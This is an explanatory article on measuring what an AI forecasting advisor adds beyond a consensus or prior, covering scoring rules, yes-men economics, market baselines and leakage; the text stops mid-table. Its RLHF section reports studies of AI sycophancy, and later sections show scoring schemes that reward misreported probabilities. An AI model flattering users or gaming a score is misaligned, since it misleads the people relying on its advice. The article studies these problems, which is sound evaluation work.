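# Measuring what an AI advisor adds beyond the prevailing view

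## Why agreement and accuracy do not show what an advisor adds

An AI advisor is a system whose forecasts, answers or arguments help people decide what to believe. People usually judge an advisor by whether its advice turned out to be right and whether those who received it approved of it. An advisor can pass both tests without telling anyone anything new. If it repeats the market price, the median expert forecast or the opinion its user has just expressed, it will be right about as often as that source, and its users will rarely object.

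Measuring what advice adds to the views people already hold is an old problem outside AI. Meteorologists have argued since the 1880s about how to credit a forecaster for skill when most questions are easy, and economists have studied how a firm can pay for expertise it cannot check.

The *advisor* is the AI system under evaluation. The *overseer* is the person or weaker model that receives the advice and judges or rewards it. The *prior* is the overseer's belief before seeing the advice, expressed as a probability. The *consensus* is the prevailing view of a group, such as a market price, a median forecast or a majority expert opinion. The *reference view* is the baseline against which an evaluator measures the advisor's contribution, and it can be either the prior or the consensus.

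### Scoring a probability

Much advice is given as a probability or can be put as one, such as an 80% chance that a drug trial succeeds. A single outcome cannot prove such a statement right or wrong, so evaluators collect many forecasts and apply a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The best known is the Brier score. If p is the stated probability and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the Brier score is the average of (p − x)² over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Somebody who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

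The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. The proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

and the only part that depends on the report, (p − q)², is smallest when p = q. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the cost of the forecaster's own uncertainty. No choice of words can lower it; the forecaster has to learn more about the event.

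Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property, such as the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Under that formula, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1, so they can expect a better score if they exaggerate.

The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.999 does barely worse on the Brier score than one who gave it 0.99 (0.998 against 0.980), but the logarithmic penalty rises from 4.6 to 6.9 in natural logarithms. A forecast of exactly 1 receives an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score therefore penalizes false certainty more harshly, but it is awkward to use where a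 single careless forecast could dominate the average.

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, regardless of where the belief came from, so a forecaster who copies the market price and sincerely believes it gets full credit. Scoring also requires a known outcome, and many questions on which people want advice have none by the time the overseer must judge the advisor. The overseer then has little to compare the advice with except their own opinion.

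### Paying for agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modeled what happens when firms judge their employees subjectively in this way. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the model in its simplest form. A boss wants to know some quantity X, such as the best value of a design parameter, and has a noisy estimate of it, B. A worker can obtain a signal S about X, which is less noisy the harder the worker works. Nobody will ever learn X itself. The boss wants to encourage effort but can only compare the worker's report with B, so pay has to depend on how close the report comes to B.

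The scheme works as long as the worker has no idea what the boss thinks. The worker's best guess at B is then the best guess at X, which is S, and a more accurate S is closer to B on average. The scheme starts to fail when the worker picks up a hint of the boss's opinion.

In an invented example, all the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for the worker's signal about X, 4 for B, the boss's estimate of X, and 5 for the hint as a guide to B. Neither party knows anything else about X. The worker measures 100, and the hint suggests that the boss is thinking of 80. A worker who wanted to estimate X would report 98, giving the hint a little weight because the boss knows something about X. But pay depends on B, and the best estimate of B is 90. So two points of the ten-point shift are honest learning and the other eight are flattery. The hint also reduces the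 reward for effort. Halving the variance of the worker's signal cuts the expected squared distance from B by 0.5 without the hint, but by only 0.13 with it. A worker who knew B exactly would report B and do no work.

The same difficulty arises when the boss is an overseer, the worker is an advisor and B is the prior. At the extreme, the overseer learns nothing from the report that earns the highest reward.

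Economists disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers report honestly. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimally designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker. If they are right, the problem comes from paying workers for closeness to the supervisor's opinion, not from subjective judgment as such. Nyman and Cummins found in *Yes-Men in Tournaments* that employees who compete for promotion become yes men when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little further information arrives, which are often the conditions in long-range forecasting.

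In a laboratory experiment reported in *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012), each manager assigned unequal payoffs to three workers after seeing their task performance and their opinions on unrelated artistic and political topics. When workers could revise their stated opinions after learning the manager's, most did. To measure how much of this came from a taste for conformity, the experimenters ran another version in which chance set the payoffs. They concluded that most of the shifting was strategic. Weaker performers shifted more. Most managers rewarded the best performer, but a significant proportion rewarded agreement. Tying managers' pay to workers' output led managers to give performance more weight, but some favouritism remained and workers continued to conform.

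### Approval as a training signal

Developers of language models use a similar incentive on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that confirm their beliefs, training rewards the model for confirming them. The resulting fault is called *sycophancy*, in which a model endorses what the user believes or wants to hear even when it is wrong.

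Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models favour endorsing a user's false belief over correcting it. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a language model generate several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest.

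It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes by this route. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of their training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded three large collections of human preference judgments. People preferred the more agreeable of two answers somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection and 1.5 in another. This margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. There were exceptions, such as a margin of 23.4 points on invalid moral and interpersonal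 claims in a collection of votes by visitors to a public website.

These results weaken the case that sycophancy originates with human raters, but they do not show that approval is a good measure of advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four different sets of instructions and tested it on a benchmark of common misconceptions, with a user who kept pressing for another answer. The model was 81.9% accurate when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. People who discussed policy questions or their own draft emails with the four versions rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The ratings and the accuracy figures come from different tasks, so no participant was knowingly preferring a wrong answer. Still, an overseer relying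 only on the ratings would have rejected the most reliable version. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with personal advice. Across 11 models, AI systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic replies, even though these replies left them surer of themselves and less willing to repair a conflict.

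### Counting right answers

Counting how often an advisor turned out to be right, instead of how often people approved of its advice, is also a flawed measure, as meteorologists found more than a century ago. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting whether conditions were favourable for tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He reported that more than 95% of his forecasts were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools his results for March to May into a single table. The same figures appear in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) and in *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian research centre CAWCR.

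| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of his 2,803 tornado forecasts, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado", without studying any weather records, would have been right 98.2% of the time.

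Someone who never forecast a tornado would therefore have given more right answers than Finley. But Finley clearly knew something about when tornadoes would occur. He caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, where, by Stephenson's calculation, random warnings issued equally often would have caught about two. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings and fewer than 1% of his forecasts of no tornado. A count of right answers doesn't reflect this skill because tornadoes are rare and his 72 false alarms outnumber his 28 hits.

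Part of the problem is reading the forecasts as a definite yes or no. Finley's wording was "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, which is closer to a statement of odds. If an evaluator treats the two phrases as certainties, the Brier score equals the error rate, which is 0.034 for Finley and 0.018 for always forecasting "no tornado". If the evaluator instead reads "favorable" as a 28% chance of a tornado and "unfavorable" as 0.85%, the frequencies in the table, Finley's score drops to 0.0153. The same forecasts then beat a constant forecast of 1.8%, the overall tornado frequency, which scores 0.0179. Taking the percentages from the same table makes Finley's score look slightly better than it should.

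Gilbert and two other critics proposed replacement measures within months. These led to the modern *skill score*, which measures a forecaster's proportional improvement over a reference forecast.

### Three advisors and one consensus

Nobody knows exactly how much information a real advisor holds, so an artificial example is easier to analyze. In it, an event starts with even odds. The consensus comes from a signal that is right 80% of the time, so it is 0.8 when the signal points to yes and 0.2 when it points to no. Three advisors each report a probability.

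The *echo* repeats the consensus. The *independent advisor* sees only a separate signal, which is right 70% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to those of the consensus signal. It reports 0.7 or 0.3. The *informed advisor* sees both signals and combines them by Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying odds. An 80% signal gives odds of 4 to 1, and a 70% signal gives 7 to 3. When both signals point to yes, the odds of yes are 28 to 3, a probability of 0.903. When only the consensus signal points to yes, the odds are 12 to 7, or 0.632. The probability of yes is 0.097 when both signals point to no, and 0.368 when only the consensus signal does.

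All three advisors report the probability q that they believe, so each one's expected Brier score is the average of q(1 − q) over the situations that arise. That gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 for the echo and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210 for the independent advisor. The two signals agree 62% of the time, so the informed advisor's score is 0.62 × 0.903 × 0.097 + 0.38 × 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.143.

| Advisor | Reports | Right verdicts | Mean squared distance from consensus | Brier score |
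|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 0.8 or 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
| Independent | 0.7 or 0.3 | 70% | 0.101 | 0.210 |
| Informed | 0.903, 0.632, 0.368 or 0.097 | 80% | 0.017 | 0.143 |

The logarithmic score ranks the three advisors in the same order, with 0.447 for the informed advisor, 0.500 for the echo and 0.611 for the independent advisor.

Counting right answers does not distinguish the informed advisor from the echo. The informed advisor's 70% signal is too weak to overturn the consensus's 80% signal, so its probability is always on the same side of 0.5 as the consensus, and its verdicts are right equally often. The informed advisor adds information by separating the consensus verdicts that deserve about 90% confidence from those that deserve about 63%.

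A reward for agreement ranks the echo first and penalizes the informed advisor by 0.017, exactly the amount by which the informed advisor's Brier score beats the echo's. The two amounts match because the informed advisor already makes full use of the consensus signal, so it departs from the consensus only where its second signal gives it reason to. Penalizing those departures therefore penalizes using the second signal.

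An evaluator can ask three questions about each of these advisors, and an advisor can do well on one and badly on another. *Is the advice accurate?* The Brier score measures this for each advisor alone. *Is it better than the reference view?* With the consensus as the reference, the informed advisor is better, the echo ties and the independent advisor is worse. *Does it add to the reference view?* The independent advisor, which ranks last on every other measure, does as well here as the informed one. An overseer who starts from the consensus of 0.8 and hears 0.3 from the independent advisor can multiply the odds and get 0.632. The echo gives the overseer no new information to combine with the consensus. Forecasting researchers say that the consensus *encompasses* the echo, because combining the two cannot improve on the consensus alone.

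An advisor can also score better than the reference view without adding information to it. Suppose an overconfident consensus always gave a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, but the outcome it favored happened only 80% of the time. Its Brier score would be 0.1825. An advisor that only changed those forecasts to 0.8 and 0.2 would get a better (lower) score of 0.160, but an overseer who already knew the consensus's track record would learn nothing about the event from the advisor.

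## Choosing the reference view and recording it before the advice arrives

How much an advisor seems to contribute depends on what the evaluator compares it with. In the three-advisor example, only the informed advisor improves on the consensus. But an overseer who knows nothing about the event and starts from even odds scores 0.25, and all three advisors improve on that: the informed advisor by 0.107, the echo by 0.090 and the independent advisor by 0.040. Both comparisons are correct, since an advisor that echoes the market is still useful to someone who never looks at it.

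### Five candidates

| Reference view | What beating it proves | What it costs | Where it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (how often similar events have happened) | The advisor can tell one case from another | Almost nothing, if records exist | New kinds of event, with no agreed set of similar cases |
| Market price | The advisor knew something the price left out, or corrected a bias in it | Nothing, if a market exists | Most private and professional questions |
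| Median of an expert panel | The advisor is more accurate than those experts' pooled judgment | Recruiting a panel for every new set of questions | Any question the panel did not answer at the time |
| Overseer's own probability | This overseer had something to learn | A minute or so per question | Any question on which the overseer has already seen the advice |
| Answer of an ordinary model without special tools | The advisor's search, tools or extra training are worth something | One model call per question | Almost nowhere, but the model's knowledge may be out of date |

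Evaluators often have to mix references, because no single one covers every question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) uses a reference that needs no AI. It takes the market price where there is a market and a base rate for statistical questions, such as whether a share price will rise. Murphy compared this reference with four AI systems that search the web, using 400 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Only Murphy's own system beat the reference significantly overall, by 3.4 points on a 100-point version of the Brier score. Most of that lead came from the statistical questions, where the reference was only a base rate. On the market questions, its lead of 2.3 points was not statistically significant. A single average hides this difference, so an evaluator who mixes references should report results for each one separately.

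An evaluator who uses a panel also has to decide how to combine its answers. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and compares it with two human panels. On one set of questions, the median answer of a public survey scored 0.145 and the mean answer 0.159, so an advisor scoring 0.150 would beat one and lose to the other. The second panel, made up of superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments), had an average of eight answers per question and sometimes only three.

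Nobody can ask a panel now what it would have said last year. The comparison in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time. The institute therefore planned a new superforecaster round for the fall.

An ordinary model can be a very weak reference or a fairly strong one. In August 2025 Alur and colleagues ran their system on live markets, 64 of which closed within days. Without search it scored 0.361, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. With search it scored 0.100, against 0.111 for the market price. The large improvement mostly shows that these questions depended on recent news. But ordinary models do much better when the prompt includes the crowd's forecast. In an April 2026 snapshot of the ForecastBench leaderboard reproduced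 by Murphy, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had the crowd forecast but no search, and scored 67.8 and 67.2. Two systems with search, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, had the same scores. The systems answered different questions, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that search added little to the crowd forecast.

The most demanding reference view is the best one the overseer could have had without the advisor. If there is a liquid market, that is usually the market price. Otherwise, it is usually the forecast of a panel or an ordinary model with access to the same public information. The overseer's own probability is also worth recording because it is the only one of the five reference views that shows whether the advice could have taught the overseer anything.

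### The recording procedure

The order of the steps matters more than the technology.

1. The evaluator writes down the question, the rule for settling it, the reference views and the score.
2. The overseer states a probability before seeing the advice. The evaluator stores it with the time and a note of what the overseer had read, including any market price.
3. The advisor commits to a forecast that it cannot change afterwards, and the evaluator saves the market price at that moment.
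4. The evaluator notes whether the advisor could see the price or other people's forecasts.
5. The overseer sees the advice.

If step 2 comes late, the overseer has to reconstruct the prior from memory, with the advice already in mind. Suppose the overseer originally gave an event a 50% chance, the advisor said 90%, and the event happened. The advice reduced the squared error from 0.25 to 0.01. An overseer who now remembers having thought "about 80%" would put the earlier error at 0.04 and credit the advisor with an improvement of 0.03 instead of 0.24. The prior also has to be a number, because the overseer can read "fairly likely" as 60% or 85% once the answer is known. The advisor should not see the prior, because in Prendergast's model even a hint of the boss's opinion pulled the worker's report toward it.

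*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) automates the third step for AI systems that forecast questions on the prediction market Polymarket. Before a deadline, each system submits a *hash* of its forecasts, a short code computed from the forecasts and a secret random number. Competitors can't work back from the code to copy the forecasts. After the deadline, the system reveals its forecasts and the secret number, and a program checks that they produce the same code. The program also records the market's mid-price at the deadline, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. The score is the price's Brier score minus the system's, so a system that repeats the price gets zero.

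A system that copies the market price is sure to score zero only if it is scored against that same price. If it copies Monday's price and is scored against Wednesday's, it will score above or below zero by luck, and slightly below on average if the price has become more accurate in between. Recording the price when each advisor commits to its forecast avoids this. Foresight Arena keeps its records on a public blockchain so that nobody has to trust the organizer, but within one organization, a time-stamped log that the advisor's developers cannot edit would serve the same purpose.

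Recording the price before the advice arrives does not help if the advisor's earlier forecasts have already moved it. Accounting for that influence is part of estimating what people would have believed without the advisor.

### What changes when the advisor can see the price

Alur and colleagues tested the effect of step 4 directly. They ran their forecaster on the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, with and without web search and with and without the market price in its prompt. They blocked the main prediction-market sites so the search could not fetch the price from them.

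| What the forecast was based on | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model, no search, no price | 0.116 |
| Model with the price, no search | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Model with search and the price | 0.075 |

Adding the price improved the model without search by 11%, but the model's changes to the price made its forecasts worse on average than the price alone. The version with search scored better than the price without being given it, which is stronger evidence of independent knowledge. Adding the price improved that version too.

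The 0.021 advantage here was measured on 76 questions, a small sample for such conclusions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an evaluator needs about 350 resolved forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over the market.

The same comparison changes the reading of an earlier result. The system that had led ForecastBench overall also had the market price in its prompt, but it scored 0.109 on these questions, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by repeating that price. Not every earlier system did worse than the price, since the best one on this subset matched it at 0.096. But the pattern has lasted. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none beat it after a correction for the number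 of tests.

Some models hardly depart from the price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports, citing the Forecasting Research Institute, that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter. An advisor can add information even when its forecasts correlate highly with the consensus, as the informed advisor in the running example does with a correlation of 0.92. But an advisor that used the same consensus equally well, with a correlation of 0.994, could improve the Brier score by only about 0.001.

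Leaving the market price out of the prompt is not enough to hide it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that human forecasts may be in a model's training data or its search results. Since May 2023, for example, people had been betting on whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasoning. Paleka et al. suggest measuring the model's advantage over the crowd, in which case the evaluator can give the model the price. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the advisor would do on a question that has no market. An evaluator who cares about such questions also needs to run the test without the price.

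The wording of the request can matter as much as what the advisor sees. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, had 13 models read companies' quarterly reports and forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. The models could see the analysts' consensus in both versions of the task. In the first, they gave a forecast directly. In the second, they gave an adjustment to the analysts' average and were told to keep it near zero unless the report contained strong evidence. The second version raised the share of forecasts that fell within the range of the individual analysts' forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%. It also increased the error against the earnings later reported, and the models beat the best individual analyst less often. An evaluator who compared the forecasts only with the analysts' forecasts would have preferred the less accurate version. The record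 should therefore include the exact prompt and whether it contained the consensus.

### Matching the price to what the model could know

A model without search has no information about events after its *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. Comparing its forecast with a market price from the day before an election mostly measures how old the model's information is. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, therefore used a cutoff-matched price, which is the question's last price on the play-money market Manifold on or before the model's cutoff.

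Douven asked 15 models about 208 questions in the main set. The market's closing price scored 0.098 and the models' average forecast scored 0.266, 2.7 times as high (lower is better). The market price at the latest model's cutoff, August 2025, scored 0.132, which reduced the ratio to 2.0. So newer information explained part of the market's lead, but the models still did much worse than a crowd with information from the same date.

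Each model now has its own reference, and this can change which one looks best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best raw score, 0.273 (lower is better), but the market price at its cutoff scored 0.132. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.328, and the price at its earlier cutoff scored 0.204. GPT-5.4 Mini therefore did better relative to its reference, trailing it by 0.124, compared with 0.141 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

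The method has two weak points. First, some markets had no bets before a model's cutoff, so Douven used their opening price, which the market's creator sets and which defaults to 0.5. This affected about 26% of the questions for the models with the earliest cutoffs and 6% for those with the latest, but leaving these questions out barely changed the average ratio. Second, many questions had been settled before the newer models' cutoffs, including 156 of the 208 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For these, the matched price is the closing price, and the answer may have been in the model's training data.

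An advisor with web search must instead be compared with the price at the time of its search, because it can find information from after its training cutoff.

### Stale and thinly traded prices

News can make a saved price outdated in minutes. On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that the model Grok 4 would come out just after July 4, and the market's probability of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%. If an evaluator had saved the price that morning and the advisor had searched the web that evening, the advisor would have seemed to have information that the market price didn't reflect.

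A few such cases can distort a result. Suppose one in five recorded prices in the running example is so old that it still stands at 0.5. The reference then scores 0.8 × 0.160 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.178. An echo that copies the up-to-date price scores 0.160 and appears to add 0.018, slightly more than the 0.017 the informed advisor really adds.

The trading record can show signs of a weak market: no trades for some time before the evaluator saved the price, a wide gap between offers to buy and to sell, or a jump soon afterwards without any new event. An evaluator can also exclude weak markets in advance. For a harder test set, Alur and colleagues left out markets that had been open for less than a week or had traded fewer than 5,000 contracts. Their system scored 0.126 on this set, worse than the price's 0.111, although it had beaten the price on the ForecastBench questions. The two sets contain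 different questions, so liquidity may not fully explain the change. The system's forecasts were still useful on the harder set, since the best combination of forecast and price gave them about a third of the weight.

### Leaked outcomes

Waiting for live questions to resolve takes months, so researchers often test models on past questions and try to hide what happened next, but the outcome can still leak. Paleka and colleagues found search results with false dates, including a page supposedly from January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Stated training cutoffs are also unreliable. The choice of questions can give the answer away too. If somebody in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a model that knows the test date can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and only her death could have settled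 the question sooner.

A slight leak of the outcome is enough to make an echo look informed. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as a shift of the forecast a fraction w of the way toward the true outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)², so a shift of half the distance removes 75% of the squared error. In the running example, a 6% shift would change the echo's forecast from 0.8 to 0.812 when the event happens and to 0.752 when it does not. Its Brier score would fall from 0.160 to 0.141, slightly better than the informed advisor's 0.143.

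Evaluators usually check for leaked answers by testing whether a model does better on questions settled before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that such a gap is weak evidence of a leak. They scored five models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, whose answers the models could not have memorized, and four of the five still did noticeably better on the older questions. A model legitimately has more information about the months close to its cutoff. To separate this advantage from memorization, an evaluator can look for a sudden drop in performance exactly at the cutoff, since the legitimate advantage should fade gradually, or compare the model with a similar one whose earlier cutoff rules out a leak.

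Developers of search-based systems also audit what the search returns. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the forecast date. When they assumed no skill on the questions with the most warnings, their score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Murphy filtered results by date, had a second model look for leaks, restricted the data tools and blocked pages likely to contain the answer. An audit by another model still flagged 1.5% of the results that got through. Each question involves many results, so at least one was flagged for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

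Leaked answers affect the comparison between advisors as well as the comparison with the reference. Douven ranked the models again on 94 questions settled after every model's cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Ninety-four questions are too few for a stable ranking, but the original order clearly depended partly on models already knowing the answers.

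### References that are weak or chosen late

A reference can also be weak because the evaluator has treated it less generously than the advisor. One common adjustment corrects for excessive caution by moving probabilities away from 50%, for example from 70% to 81%. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, a model's earlier win over the human crowd on 177 questions depended on adjusting the model's forecasts this way but not the crowd's. Alur and colleagues adjusted both, and their system stayed slightly ahead of the superforecasters even with the adjustment that suited the superforecasters best.

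If the evaluator chooses the reference after seeing the results, that choice can determine whether the advisor appears to add anything. The AIA Forecaster beats the market price on one set of questions and loses to it on another. Alur and colleagues reported both sets, so readers can see that the results differ. An advisor can also beat the mean of a panel while losing to its median. Warning signs include a reference that appears only in the final write-up, a change of panel or price date without a stated reason, and a comparison with the base rate on questions that had a liquid market. The evaluator can prevent this problem by naming one main reference in the first step of the recording procedure and reporting the other comparisons alongside it, whatever the results.

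## Scoring the advice against the reference view

Once a question has resolved, the evaluator can score the advice and the reference view with the same rule. The evaluator must then decide whether to subtract one score from the other or divide one by the other.

Subtraction gives what Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the *Alpha Score*, the reference's average Brier score minus the advisor's. It is positive when the advisor did better. Division gives the *Brier skill score*,

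1 − (advisor's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score)

which is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for one who only matches the reference, and negative for one who does worse. With the consensus as the reference, the three advisors come out as follows.

| Advisor | Brier score | Alpha Score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | 0.160 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.210 | −0.050 | −0.31 |
| Informed | 0.143 | +0.017 | +0.11 |

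Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, describes a skill score as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would bring. On that interpretation, the informed advisor achieves 11% of the possible gain over the consensus. This is the most any advisor could achieve here, because nobody who has only these two signals can score better than 0.143.

The ratio also magnifies small leads over a strong reference. A lead of 0.017 gives a skill score of 0.07 if the reference scores 0.25, and 0.35 if the reference scores 0.05.

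Neither measure has a zero that marks no skill regardless of the reference. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that forecasters with no skill cannot all get the same expected score under a wide class of proper scores, including the Brier score. For example, someone who picks probabilities at random between 0 and 1 has an expected Brier score of 1/3. Measured against that random guesser, someone who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 has a skill score of 0.25.

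If all the advisors answer the same questions, subtracting the same reference score from each advisor's score changes only where zero lies, not the advisors' order or the gaps between them. The informed advisor leads the independent one by 0.067 whether or not we subtract the consensus score.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that when scores are compared across different sets of questions, differences in predictability can be mistaken for differences in skill. Subtracting the reference's score removes much, but not all, of this effect. On questions where a well-calibrated market price is 97%, the market's expected score is 0.029, so an advisor can improve on it by at most that much on average. Where the price is 50%, the maximum average improvement is 0.25.

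### When a false report pays

The difference keeps the scoring rule proper. If the reference is b, and an advisor believes the probability is q but reports p, its expected Alpha Score is

(b − q)² − (p − q)²

The advisor controls only the second term, which is the same as in the Brier score alone, so an honest report is still best whatever the reference is.

This holds only if the advisor cannot move the reference. Suppose an evaluator includes the advisor in the panel, so that the reference becomes the average of the consensus and the advisor's forecast. If the consensus is 0.8, an informed advisor that believes 0.632 would do best by reporting 0.688. Reporting the higher number makes its forecast less accurate, but also moves the reference further from what it believes.

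The ratio can reward a false report even if the advisor cannot influence the reference. The effect is largest when the evaluator computes a separate ratio for each question and averages the results. Suppose the same advisor believes the probability is 0.632 and the consensus is 0.8. The consensus has a squared error of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Dividing by these numbers gives the advisor's squared error sixteen times as much weight if the event happens. The advisor therefore gets its best expected score by multiplying its odds by sixteen and reporting 0.965, which is above the consensus even though its evidence suggests the consensus is already too high.

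An informed advisor that reports honestly under this scheme scores −0.11 on average, and the echo scores 0. The evaluator would conclude that the informed advisor is worse than a copy of the consensus.

Dividing the totals once for the whole set of questions instead does much less harm. Allan Murphy compared the two versions in *Hedging and Skill Scores for Probability Forecasts* (1973). Both are improper, but the version based on individual forecasts can encourage a good deal of *hedging*, or reporting something other than one's belief. The collective version generally encourages only a little, and it is close to proper from about 100 forecasts. In the running example, the advisor's true belief is 0.632. If it expects the consensus to be right on 80% of the other questions, its best report under the collective version is 0.746 for a set of ten questions and 0.641 for a set of a hundred.

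The ratio can reward an advisor for misreporting its probabilities when the denominator, the reference score, depends on how the questions turn out. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that if the reference score is a constant, such as one calculated from the long-run frequency in earlier data, the ratio is as proper as the Brier score. A market price's score can't serve as that constant because it isn't known until the questions resolve. An evaluator who wants honest probabilities can reward the difference between the two scores and publish the ratio afterwards as a summary.

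### What a lead over the reference is made of

An advisor can score better than the reference view because it separates likely events from unlikely ones better, or because its probabilities match the observed frequencies better. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) gives a formula that measures these two effects separately.

Sort the forecasts into groups by the stated probability. In a group where the advisor said p, suppose the event happened a fraction o of the time. The average Brier score in that group is

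o(1 − p)² + (1 − o)p² = (p − o)² + o(1 − o)

This is the identity that proved the Brier score proper, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. Next, average over all the groups, weighting each by its number of forecasts, and write ō for the frequency of the event over all the questions. The average of o² exceeds ō² by the variance of o, so the average of o(1 − o) is ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (o − ō)². Therefore

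Brier score = ō(1 − ō) + average of (p − o)² − average of (o − ō)²

The term ō(1 − ō) is the *uncertainty*, which depends on the questions and is the same for every forecaster. The average of (p − o)² is the *reliability*, which measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The average of (o − ō)² is the *resolution*, which measures how much outcome frequencies differ across the forecaster's groups, so higher is better.

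In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert (2016) calculates reliability and resolution as differences between average Brier scores, which makes them easier to picture. Reliability is how much the forecaster's average score would fall if each stated probability were replaced with the frequency observed in its group. Resolution is how much lower the average score of those corrected forecasts is than that of someone who gives the overall frequency every time.

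Sergeant Finley's 2,803 tornado forecasts, for example, have an uncertainty of 0.0179 and a resolution of 0.0025, which measures the real knowledge in them. Treating his two phrases as certainties gives a reliability term of 0.0186, about seven times the resolution. The term falls to zero if each phrase is instead taken to mean the frequency with which tornadoes actually followed it.

The uncertainty term cancels when two forecasters answer the same questions, so an advisor's Alpha Score is its gain in resolution plus its reduction in miscalibration. An advisor can reduce miscalibration without any new facts. For example, the overconfident consensus described earlier always says 0.95 or 0.05 but is right only 80% of the time, so an advisor could earn a positive score just by changing those forecasts to 0.80 and 0.20.

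| Forecast | Uncertainty | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
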